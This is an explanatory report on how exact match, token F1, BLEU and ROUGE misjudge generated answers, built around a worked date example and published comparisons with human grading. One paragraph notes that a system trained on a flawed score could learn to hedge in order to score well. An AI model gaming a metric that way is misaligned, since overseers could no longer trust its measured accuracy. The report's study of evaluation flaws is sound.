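# Why F1, BLEU and embedding similarity can mislead when scoring generated answers to questions

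## Questions, reference answers and what a score is for

Automatic answer scoring tests question-answering systems, today mostly large language models, without a person reading every answer. A dataset pairs each question with an answer that its makers treat as correct, called the *reference answer* or *gold answer*. The system gets the question and produces a *candidate answer*. A program compares the two answers and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, then averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of questions. Most readers of a results table take this average as the share of questions the system got right.

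The program measures how closely an answer resembles the reference, as a proxy for correctness. Some scores compare words. Exact match requires the two texts to be identical after light cleaning, token F1 measures how many words they share, and BLEU and ROUGE count shared words or runs of words. Other scores, such as cosine similarity and BERTScore, compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent texts so that related ones lie close together.

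How well resemblance to a reference answer measures quality depends on the kind of answer. A short factual answer names one thing, such as a date or a capital city, so few wordings are acceptable and the whole answer is either right or wrong. A long explanatory answer makes many statements, some of which can be right while others are wrong or missing, and no two experts would write it in the same words. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research questions, the experts' reference answers average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320, and only one model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote less than the experts. Much of the extra text was section headings, uncontested elements of a statute and background that the question did not require. A score based on shared words would count all of it as mismatch, whether or not it stated the law correctly.

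Researchers use such scores on long answers anyway, largely because expert review is expensive. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 737 free-text questions to a range of models, so expert review would have meant grading roughly 11,000 answers. The paper scores them automatically and warns that its wording-based metrics give higher scores to answers that reuse the reference's exact words, do not assess legal correctness, and are low even for good answers.

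### Where the scores came from

The common word-based scores were designed for tasks other than scoring a chatbot's free-form answers. Exact match and token F1 come from reading-comprehension tests, above all the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the smallest segment that answered each one, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. A system taking the test also had to pick a segment of the paragraph, so the reference and candidate answers were both excerpts from the same text. Rajpurkar and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones.

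To measure how well people do on the test, the researchers collected at least two more answers to each question in the parts of the dataset reserved for evaluation, and scored one person's answer against the others'. People reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, so nearly a quarter of human answers failed exact match even under conditions about as favourable to it as possible. Most mismatches arose because one person included a non-essential phrase that another left out ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"), and few came from real disagreement about the answer.

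BLEU was introduced in 2002 for machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 for summarization. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews the original evidence for each. BLEU's inventors tested it on Chinese-to-English translation, and ROUGE's on a standard set of summarization tasks. Both tests measured how well scores correlated with human judgments of whole systems. A score can pass such a test and still be wrong about many individual outputs, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A translated passage or a summary also usually runs to a sentence or more, where one odd word does little harm, but one wrong word in a three-word date can make the answer wrong. Oliva and colleagues therefore doubt that a score built for one task can simply be used for another.

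### What changes when a model writes the answer

Question answering later moved from supplied passages to open-domain tasks, in which the system gets only the question. A generative system can word its answer as it likes, but researchers kept the scoring procedure from reading comprehension. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that the stored list of references therefore no longer covers every acceptable answer. For example, "Jicheng" is a credible answer to a question about the earlier name of Beijing, but exact match rejects it because it is not in the dataset's list.

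The other difficulty is that chat models often add text around a bare fact. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, including 126 factual questions with answers like "Paris" or "12". They counted the characters in each reply beyond the shortest sufficient answer, and the median excess differed between models by an order of magnitude. The extra text can be a restatement of the question, a generic caveat or an opening pleasantry. A likely cause is training on preference judgments, which tend to favour longer replies. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) explains that when the correct answer is inside a longer text, metrics meant for concise extracts give it an unfairly low score.

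Results on LoCoMo suggest how much the form of an answer alone can affect its score. This benchmark of long-term memory, introduced by Maharana, Lee and colleagues in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024), asks questions about conversations that average 600 turns, spread over up to 32 sessions. Its creators report the results as F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) kept one model fixed, GPT-4o-mini with the conversation in its context, and changed only the instructions for answering. Average F1 was 18.7% with a prompt from another memory paper, 36.1% with the LoCoMo paper's own prompt and 52.9% with a prompt for terse answers. The paper attributes the entire difference to wordiness. The three figures cannot prove that, since a prompt may also change how often a model is right, but a near-tripling would be hard to explain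 without differences in wordiness.

One response is to make the generated answers resemble the reference answers. LoCoMo's annotators took their answers directly from the conversations as far as possible, so *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) told its models to answer in exact words from the conversation. This instruction restores something like the conditions of 2016, but it also makes the score depend partly on how well a model follows it.

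### One question, six candidates

A question from LoCoMo will serve as the running example. It is "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?", and the reference answer is "7 May 2023". The six candidates are:

- A: "May 7, 2023"
- B: "Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023."
- C: "8 May 2023"
- D: "Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023, with her brother."
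- E: "either 7 May 2023 or 8 May 2023"
- F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023"

A, B and C come from *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compares systems that give language models a memory of past conversations. A is the paper's shortened version of B. This report adds D, E and F. The brother in D is made up, and that detail counts as false.

A and B are correct, and C is wrong by a day. D has the right date but adds a false claim, so its grade depends on whether the grader checks only what the question asked for or every claim in the answer. E gives both the right date and a wrong one without indicating which is correct, so it doesn't count as an answer. F negates the statement in the reference.

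### Measuring how often a score is wrong

A *false rejection* is a correct answer that the scorer marks as wrong, such as rejecting B because it is a full sentence. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the scorer marks as correct, such as accepting C because it is only a day off. "Jicheng" was a false rejection in a real dataset. Kamalloo and colleagues give an example of a false acceptance. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered "Jack Nicholson" in fluent detail. Automatic evaluation accepted the answer, but they count it as wrong because he won in 1976. When scores are fractions, someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as correct, and raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

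To say that a scorer is wrong, one needs a better judgment to hold it against, normally that of people, and people disagree as well. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them. If two graders each mark 95% of answers correct at random, without reading any, they still agree about 90% of the time. *Kappa* removes this effect:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, illustrates chance agreement with two observers who each toss a fair coin and so agree half the time. p_e is also about 0.5 for the human grading by Kamalloo and colleagues. Their two graders disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, an observed agreement of 0.864. Kappa is therefore about (0.864 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.73,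 and the published value is 72.8%.

*Rank correlation* measures how similarly two methods rank systems. A common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of systems that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank three systems X, Y, Z and a score ranks them X, Z, Y, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is 1/3. Across the 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested, tau with human grading was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.23 means that exact match put about 62% of pairs in the same order as human grading, compared with 50% expected by chance.

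The third measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns single answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it in the same way for patients with and without a disease. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, a high value shows that a usable threshold may exist, but not where it lies or whether it would suit another dataset.

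### Three uses of the number

Whether a given error rate is tolerable depends on what people want the score for. The most demanding reading is as an accuracy: this system answers 80% of questions correctly. Let p be the true share of correct answers, r the fraction of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and a the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

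With p = 0.8, r = 0.1 and a = 0.4, the measured accuracy is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. This equals the true accuracy, p, even though the scorer has misjudged 16 answers in every 100. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, and with a = 0 and the same p and r, the measured accuracy would be 0.72.

A score can be inaccurate and still rank systems correctly. If r and a are the same for all systems and add up to less than 1, the formula lowers or raises every result but keeps the order. This is the usual defence of a strict score, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of whether a first-token cue helps models recall facts, gives it some support. Exact match came out below the accuracy measured by a model judge (a language model prompted to grade answers), because it rejects correct answers with extra words, yet exact match and F1 both rose with the cue for every model. But the order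 can change when error rates differ between systems, as they do when some systems are wordier than others. Suppose a terse system is right 70% of the time and has 5% of its correct answers rejected, while a wordy one is right 80% of the time and has 30% rejected. With no false acceptances, they score 66.5% and 56%, so the less accurate system ranks higher. Comparisons of memory systems run this risk because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the official versions of these systems come with different answering prompts. *MGRetrieval* (2026) still uses F1 and BLEU as its primary metrics on LoCoMo, following the benchmark's official procedure.

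The score can also serve as a training target. Oliva and colleagues note that automatic metrics have let practitioners develop and fine-tune systems without human feedback. A scorer used only for measurement doesn't change the answers it scores, but training on its scores shifts the answers toward whatever scores well. If hedges like E scored higher than an honest guess at a single date, a system trained on that score would learn to hedge, and a false acceptance that was rare at the start of training could become common by the end.

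## Exact match and token F1

Exact match and token F1 both begin by normalizing the texts to remove differences nobody would count as errors. Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced the normalization rules with SQuAD, and later work copied them. The rules convert both texts to lower case and delete punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". In the running example, the reference answer, "7 May 2023", becomes "7 may 2023", and candidate A, "May 7, 2023", becomes "may 7 2023".

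Exact match gives 1 if the two cleaned texts are identical and 0 otherwise. A gets 0 because its day and month are in a different order. The other five candidates also get 0. This score is right for C, E and F, but not for A and B.

Token F1 ignores word order. The program splits each cleaned text at the spaces into words, or *tokens*, and then works in four steps:

1. Overlap: count the words that the two texts share. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the text that has fewer copies of it. E has "may" and "2023" twice, but its overlap with the reference is still three.
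2. Precision = overlap / number of words in the candidate.
3. Recall = overlap / number of words in the reference.
4. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

The last formula simplifies to 2 × overlap / (candidate words + reference words). C, "8 May 2023", shares two words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67. A shares all three and gets an F1 of 1.

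When a question has several references, the program compares the candidate with each one and keeps the best score. It then averages these best scores over all questions. With "May 7, 2023" as a second reference, A would pass exact match. B's F1 would not change, because the two references contain the same words.

Partial credit suited SQuAD, where both systems and people often included a word too many or too few when they took an answer from the paragraph. On SQuAD's development set, people's F1 against one another was 95.4% for names of persons but 82.4% for verb phrases, whose boundaries are less obvious. A SQuAD answer that matches two thirds of the reference's words usually covers roughly the right stretch of text. A date that matches two thirds of the words can still give the wrong day, because F1 gives "7" no more weight than "2023".

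### How length lowers the score of a correct answer

Suppose the reference has g words, and a correct candidate has n words that include all g of them. Its recall is 1 and its precision is g/n, so

F1 = 2g / (n + g)

With a three-word reference, F1 falls from 1 at three words to 0.67 at six, 0.5 at nine and 0.26 at twenty, although the answer is correct throughout. Now take a wrong candidate of g words that shares k of them with the reference. Its precision and recall are both k/g, and so is its F1. The correct candidate scores below the wrong one when

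2g / (n + g) < k/g, or n > 2g²/k − g

For C, g is 3 and k is 2, which gives n > 6. Any correct answer longer than six words therefore scores below the wrong date. B has ten words after normalization and scores 6/13, or 0.46.

A longer reference makes this worse. If the wrong answer differs from the reference in a single word, k is g − 1 and the limit becomes g + 2 + 2/(g − 1) words. A correct answer can therefore add three words to a three-word reference without scoring lower than the wrong one, but only two words to a ten-word reference. One-word references are an exception, since a wrong one-word answer shares no words with the reference and scores 0. But the correct reply "yes, he is member of the band" still scores only 0.29 against the reference "yes".

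F1 also depends on what the program counts as a word. Wu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.375 for B and 0.857 for A. Counting every comma and full stop as a word and keeping "the" reproduces these scores. With SQuAD normalization, B scores 0.46 and A scores 1.

| Candidate | Correct? | Words after normalization | F1, SQuAD normalization | F1, punctuation and articles counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
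| A: "May 7, 2023" | yes | 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| C: "8 May 2023" | no | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| E: "either 7 May 2023 or 8 May 2023" | no | 8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023" | no | 8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B: full sentence, right date | yes | 10 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| D: B plus an invented brother | right date, false detail | 13 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

C has no punctuation or articles, so it scores 0.67 under both rules. B scores below all three wrong answers under both rules, including F, which denies that Caroline went on that day. Any threshold low enough to accept B therefore also accepts C, E and F. Token F1 also ignores word order. "Caroline may have gone with 7 friends in 2023" doesn't give a date, but it scores 0.50 because three of its nine words, "may", "7" and "2023", match the reference.

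Normalization can also prevent a correct answer from matching the reference. In *RecMem*, a paper on a memory system for language-model agents, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reference "16 March, 2023" and the answer "Gina opened her online clothing store on 2023-03-16". They put the F1 of this correct answer near 0. Under SQuAD normalization it is exactly 0, because deleting the hyphens turns the date into a single token, "20230316", which the reference doesn't contain.

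### The 2023 comparison with human grading

Measuring how many correct answers exact match misses requires grading answers by hand, which Kamalloo and colleagues did in 2023 with models that are now several generations old. They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google queries with short reference answers, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten systems searched Wikipedia for passages and took their answers from those passages. The other two were InstructGPT without retrieval, one prompted with only the question and the other also given 64 sample questions and answers.

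Two of the paper's authors graded the answers without knowing which system had produced each one or whether it was a reference answer. They could use a search engine, and a third grader settled disagreements. The table shows scores for five of the systems, in percent.

| System | Exact match | F1 | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
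| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

Human grading raised the accuracy of the 12 systems by 24 points on average, but the gain ranged from 13 points for DPR to 59 for InstructGPT without examples. R2-D2 and InstructGPT without examples were equally accurate under human grading, yet they were 40 points apart on exact match and 34 points apart on F1. These uneven errors explain why both scores ranked the systems so differently from the human graders. The 64 examples raised InstructGPT's exact match by 21 points but its human-graded accuracy by only 4, which suggests that much of the shortfall in exact match came from the form of its answers.

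The graders accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, and Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

- About half (50.3%) meant the same as a reference in other words. Some used another form of a name ("B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar"), some added or dropped a minor word ("ordinary citizens" for "citizens"), and some put the reference inside an explanation.
- Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?". The United States Postal Service is a correct answer, but the reference list lacked it.
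- In 15.0% the answer was more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" against "July 4, 1960".
- About 14% came from faults in the dataset. Some questions were ambiguous, and some references were wrong. One named "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

Of the 493 answers, 10.1% contained the reference inside an explanation. Wordiness was therefore a minor cause across these 12 systems, most of which wrote short answers. For systems that write short answers, the larger problem was an incomplete list of references.

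Kamalloo and colleagues also tested automatic graders that judge meaning, and these made the opposite error of accepting wrong answers. People had rejected 86 answers that InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples. The researchers found content that no source supported in 47 of them, typically in a long statement with extra detail. InstructGPT, prompted as a grader, accepted 30 of the 47. A classifier trained to recognize equivalent answers accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Exact match would reject such long statements because they are never identical to a short reference.

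### Containment and word recall

The length penalty comes entirely from precision, so leaving precision out removes it. *Containment* gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the candidate. *Word recall*, or simply recall, is the share of reference words that the candidate contains, as in step 3. Both are common and go by various names. *Cite Pretrain* (2025), a study of how to make models cite their training documents, uses containment on questions with several short reference answers. Its "Exact Match Recall" counts how many of these answers appear word for word in the output.

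A and B have a recall of 1, but so do D, E and F. The brother in D, the second date in E and the "not" in F are all additions, and additions don't lower recall. An answer that listed every day of May 2023 would also get 1. C gets 0.67, so a grader that required a recall of 1 would at least reject the wrong date.

Containment does worse on this example. It requires the reference's words to appear in the same order, so it rejects both correct answers (A and B) and one wrong answer (D), which all say "May 7", and accepts the other two wrong answers (E and F). Adding a second reference, "May 7, 2023", would make it accept A and B, but also D. A program that compares characters instead of whole words would also accept "17 May 2023", which contains the string "7 May 2023".

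Regular expressions are search patterns that extend containment to several wordings. For example, one pattern can allow both orders of day and month. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on 444 questions from an older test whose references are such patterns. Across seven systems, pattern matching gave scores that were on average 9.9 points lower than human grading. It ranked the systems in the same order as the human graders, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. Exact match was much further from human grading on NQ-Open, though that comparison used different questions and more systems. But a pattern that finds either form of the date still accepts E and F.

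Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, proposed scoring answers by recall and measuring additions separately. They studied systems that receive passages along with the question. An answer is *correct* if the part that addresses the question is right. If someone asks for the capital of Canada, a remark about Ottawa's population does not affect correctness. An answer is *faithful* if the passages support everything in it. They measured correctness by recall against the reference, and faithfulness by *K-Precision*, the share of the answer's words that appear in the passages.

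In one example, the question is "Where are One Direction from?" and the reference answer is "London, England". The reply "One Direction are from London, England" has an exact match of 0, an F1 of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The model's full reply also mentions Mullingar, which is true but not supported by the supplied passage. This addition lowers F1 to 0.36 and also lowers K-Precision, while recall stays at 1.

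The test of the proposal used 1,200 answers from four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) on three datasets. The models were always given the passage containing the answer, among others, so that any errors came from the models themselves. Graduate students marked 961 answers as correct and 239 as wrong. The table gives the average score for each group.

| | Exact match | F1 | Recall | GPT-4 as grader |
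|---|---|---|---|---|
| 961 correct answers | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 239 wrong answers | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Exact match rejected 78% of the correct answers and accepted one of the 239 wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 accepted 39% of the correct answers. (Elsewhere the paper gives 39% as the share that F1 missed, but the median F1 of correct answers was 0.33, below the threshold, so F1 must have missed more than half.) Recall separated correct from wrong answers far better than F1 and nearly as well as GPT-4, at almost no cost. Wrong answers also scored higher on recall than on any other measure in the table, as one would expect, since recall ignores extra words in an answer.

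Adlakha and colleagues also examined 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less. The most common reason for the low scores was that the answer was more elaborate than the reference. This makes recall a better remedy for chat models than it would have been for the older systems, since the result was different on NQ-Open, where most of the systems gave terse answers.

K-Precision is too weak a check on additions for the two-part scheme. Suppose the source passage contains every word of D except "brother". D's K-Precision is 12/13, or 0.92, and a harmless paraphrase with two words not in the passage would score lower. If the passage contains "did" and "not" anywhere, F can score 1. Copying also raises the score. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) compared an ordinary system that answers from retrieved passages with variants that first highlight relevant text and then summarize it. On one dataset,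 K-Precision was 0.76 for the ordinary system and 0.69 to 0.70 for the variants. Model judges did not support this ordering, which the paper explains by saying that K-Precision rewards verbatim quotation.

### The gap in 2026

Word-overlap scores still differ from judged correctness with newer models. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on questions about invented events, so the models had to rely on the supplied documents. The median reference answer was two words long. Across 171,228 answers, the model judge never rejected an exact match, but 32.0% of all answers were judged correct without matching verbatim. Exact match and F1 fell gradually as answers got longer, while recall followed the judge's ratings. An exact match is therefore still very strong evidence that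 a short answer is right, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) scored the same outputs of one memory system in two ways on LoCoMo, the source of the running example. Token F1 averaged 32.45 over the four question types. A model judge, told to accept any answer whose key facts match the reference, gave 59.97, which is 27.5 points higher. For the last column, the same judge separately sorted the answers into correct ones and three kinds of failure.

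| Question type | F1 | Judged accuracy | Gap in points | Sorted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 51.10 | 58.57 | 7.5 | 55% |
| One session needed | 44.66 | 63.50 | 18.8 | 63% |
| Several sessions needed | 23.48 | 55.32 | 31.8 | 32% |
| Outside knowledge needed | 10.54 | 62.50 | 52.0 | 42% |

The gap is smallest for questions about times, whose answers allow few wordings, and largest for questions that need outside knowledge, whose answers can take many forms. It reflects both F1's strictness and the judge's leniency. Singh calls the judge generous, and the last column supports that. When the judge had to sort the answers into classes, it put only 42% of the outside-knowledge answers and 32% of the several-session answers in the correct class. That lowers the average over the four question types to about 48, still 15 points above F1. Only human grading of these outputs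 could show how much of the 27.5 points comes from each cause.

Average F1 also mixes full, partial and zero credit, so it can't be read as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Wu and colleagues report an F1 of 46.62 and a judged accuracy of 80.81 for a memory system called Zep, after shortening all answers. If Zep's wrong answers scored 0.10 on average, as wrong answers did for Adlakha and colleagues, its correct ones would average about 0.55. The gap was smaller for MemoChat, the weakest system in the comparison, which scored 7.14 on F1 and 9.87 on judged accuracy, because it had few correct answers that could lose credit. The judge in this study was also instructed to be generous and accept an answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference.

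Short answers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Dai and colleagues kept the usual limits on answer length for LoCoMo, such as fewer than five words, and their system still scored 0.469 on F1 against 81.1 with a model judge. They treat the judge as the primary measure and report F1 for comparison with earlier work.

Exact match and F1 work better when the answers being compared have the same form and the references list alternative names. Both conditions held in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the study of first-token cues, and the two metrics showed the same gains from the cue as the model judge in all seven languages. On a sample of answers, the judge agreed with researcher-checked labels 93% of the time. Most of its errors were rejecting correct answers produced with the cue, so leniency toward the cue is unlikely to explain the gains.

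## BLEU and ROUGE

Unlike token F1, BLEU and ROUGE can take word order into account by matching *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. "7 May 2023" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("7 May" and "May 2023") and one 3-gram. Matching runs is useful for scoring translations, because the right words in a jumbled order make a bad sentence. But "May 7, 2023" and "7 May 2023" are the same date and have no 2-gram in common.

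### How BLEU works

BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") measures how much of the candidate also occurs in the reference. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each n from 1 to 4, count the candidate's n-grams that match the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as *clipping*. Without clipping, all three words of "May May May" would match "7 May 2023". With it, only one does.
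2. Divide each count by the number of n-grams of that length in the candidate. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄.
3. Take their geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).
4. Multiply by the *brevity penalty*. If the candidate has c words and the reference r, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The penalty exists because precision alone favours very short texts. The answer "May" has a 1-gram precision of 1, but it is a third as long as the reference, so its brevity penalty is e^(−2), or 0.14. Two common variants are BLEU-2, which stops at 2-grams, and BLEU-1, which uses only single words.

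BLEU was designed to score a whole test set at once. It adds up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before dividing, and it computes one brevity penalty from the total lengths. Suppose a system answers two questions that have three-word references. It copies one reference exactly and answers the other as in B, with ten words, three matching words and no matching 2-gram. Scored separately, the answers get a BLEU-2 of 1 and 0, which average 0.50. When the counts are pooled, p₁ is 6/13 and p₂ is 2/11, so BLEU-2 is 0.29. The longer answer affects the pooled score more because it supplies most of the n-grams. Its extra length can also offset the shortness of other answers when the brevity penalty is computed.

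BLEU also allows several references per sentence. An n-gram can match any of them, so more wordings earn credit. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes a translation system that scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, where scores are multiplied by 100, as is usual in translation research. In the running example, adding "May 7, 2023" as a second reference would raise A's BLEU-2 from 0 to 1 and B's from 0 to 0.26.

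### Why short references break BLEU

BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its factors is zero. The reference "7 May 2023" has no 4-grams to match, so p₄ is 0 for every answer of four words or more. An answer of three words or fewer has no 4-grams either, so its p₄ is 0/0, even if it exactly matches the reference. Standard BLEU is therefore zero or undefined for every answer to this question, unless the program drops the 4-grams or replaces the zeros.

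Replacing the zeros is called *smoothing*. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven ways of doing it. The table shows the scores that three of them give to B, the correct full sentence, and F, which denies that Caroline went on that day. These and all later scores for the six candidates use SQuAD normalization, so B has ten words and F has eight.

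| Smoothing method | BLEU-4 of B (correct) | BLEU-4 of F (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Replace each count of 0 with 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Replace successive counts of 0 with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Add 1 to matches and totals for n ≥ 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

B's score varies fivefold across the three methods, although the answer stays the same, and F scores higher than B under all three. Adding 1 also changes the 4-gram precision of three-word answers from 0/0 to 1/1, a perfect score, even though these answers contain no 4-grams.

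*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example using *glosses*, the written labels that researchers use for signs in a sign language. It scores a sequence of seven glosses against a reference of ten. A widely used program gives the sequence a BLEU of 25.61 with its default rules for splitting text, which break the labels into pieces, and 10.18 with the labels left whole. The whole labels share no 3-gram or 4-gram with the reference, so two of the four precisions behind the 10.18 come entirely from smoothing, and the score would be 0 without it.

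### ROUGE and the six candidates

ROUGE is a family of scores, one of which, ROUGE-N, originally measured recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. Many papers now report the harmonic mean of this recall and the corresponding precision instead, and the scores below do the same. Computed this way, ROUGE-1 equals token F1 if both use the same normalization.

ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If its length is l, and the candidate and reference have n and m words, then precision is l/n, recall is l/m, and

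ROUGE-L = 2l / (n + m)

For C, "8 May 2023", the longest common subsequence is "May 2023", so ROUGE-L is 4/6, or 0.67. B's longest common subsequence also has two words, because "May 7 2023" and "7 May 2023" put the day and month in different orders, so only one of the two can count along with the year. B's ROUGE-L is 4/13, or 0.31.

C's BLEU-2 score is √(2/3 × 1/2), or 0.58, because two of its three words and one of its two 2-grams match. B gets 0 because it contains neither "7 May" nor "May 2023".

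| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "May 7, 2023" | yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B: full sentence, right date | yes | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| C: "8 May 2023" | no | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D: B plus an invented brother | right date, false detail | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E: "either 7 May 2023 or 8 May 2023" | no | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
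| F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023" | no | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2 score all three wrong answers above both correct ones, so their AUROC is 0. The six candidates were chosen to expose such failures, so this result doesn't estimate how well the scores work on ordinary answers. ROUGE-L penalizes differences in word order less, but it still doesn't distinguish A, the right date, from C, the wrong one. BLEU-1 ranks the candidates in the same order as token F1.

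If B gave the date as "7 May 2023", its BLEU-2 would be 0.26 and its ROUGE-L 0.46, both still below C's. The order of day and month therefore explains only part of B's low scores, and the rest comes from its length.

### Length, repetition and copied questions

BLEU treats short and long answers differently. The brevity penalty lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference, but no matching penalty exists for one that is longer. Extra words reduce BLEU only by lowering precision. With a short reference, this is a severe reduction. A correct answer of n words that contains a three-word reference in its original order has

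BLEU-2 = √(6 / (n(n − 1)))

The BLEU score is 0.45 at six words, 0.26 at ten and 0.13 at twenty. F1 falls less steeply, to 0.26 at twenty words, because it also counts recall, which is perfect here. BLEU penalizes an incomplete answer less. "May 2023" leaves out the day, but both its words and its only 2-gram match, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score, to 0.61. That is higher than the score for the wrong date in C and far higher than the score for the complete answer in B.

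With long references, extra text can raise a score instead, even when it adds nothing useful. Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" and the reference "The sky is blue because the air scatters blue light". Counting every word, a reply that repeats the question once has a ROUGE-L of 0.40. Repeating it twice raises this to 0.50, because the second copy supplies more of the reference's words in the right order. BLEU-2 rises from 0.16 to 0.26 because the doubled text is as long as the reference and avoids the brevity penalty, although clipping limits the credit for repeated words. "Nitrogen and oxygen deflect short wavelengths more than long ones" is a correct explanation but scores 0 on both metrics.

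Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that this happens on a real benchmark. They used ELI5, which has questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and about 12 user-written reference answers for each. A public leaderboard ranked systems by the ROUGE-L between a generated answer and the closest reference, combined with a measure of whether the system had found the right documents. They built a system that took first place, then compared it with two strategies that don't answer the question. One copied the question five times, and the other returned a random answer from the training data. As an upper comparison, they scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers. The table gives results on the 1,507 validation questions. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that write answers from retrieved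 documents.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | 26.7 |
| The team's own system | 24.4 | 25.6 |

The copied question beat both earlier systems on ROUGE-L. On the leaderboard's hidden test questions, it scored 16.9, above RAG (14.1) but slightly below BART + DPR (17.4). Token F1 ranked the answers better, with the copied question last and the human answer first, though the human answer was only about one point ahead of the team's system.

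Volunteers then compared the system's answers with the longest human answers, without knowing which was which. In 68% of 203 ratings, they found that the human answer addressed the question better, and in 14% they preferred the system's. Annotators said both answers were often fluent but one eventually drifted off topic. An answer about why boats are white, generated with a less predictable setting of the same system, included the claim that "many boats have an airbreathing function".

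The human answers may also score low because Reddit users can read earlier replies and avoid repeating them, which makes the references for one question overlap less than independently written answers would. But this can't explain why copying the question scored so well.

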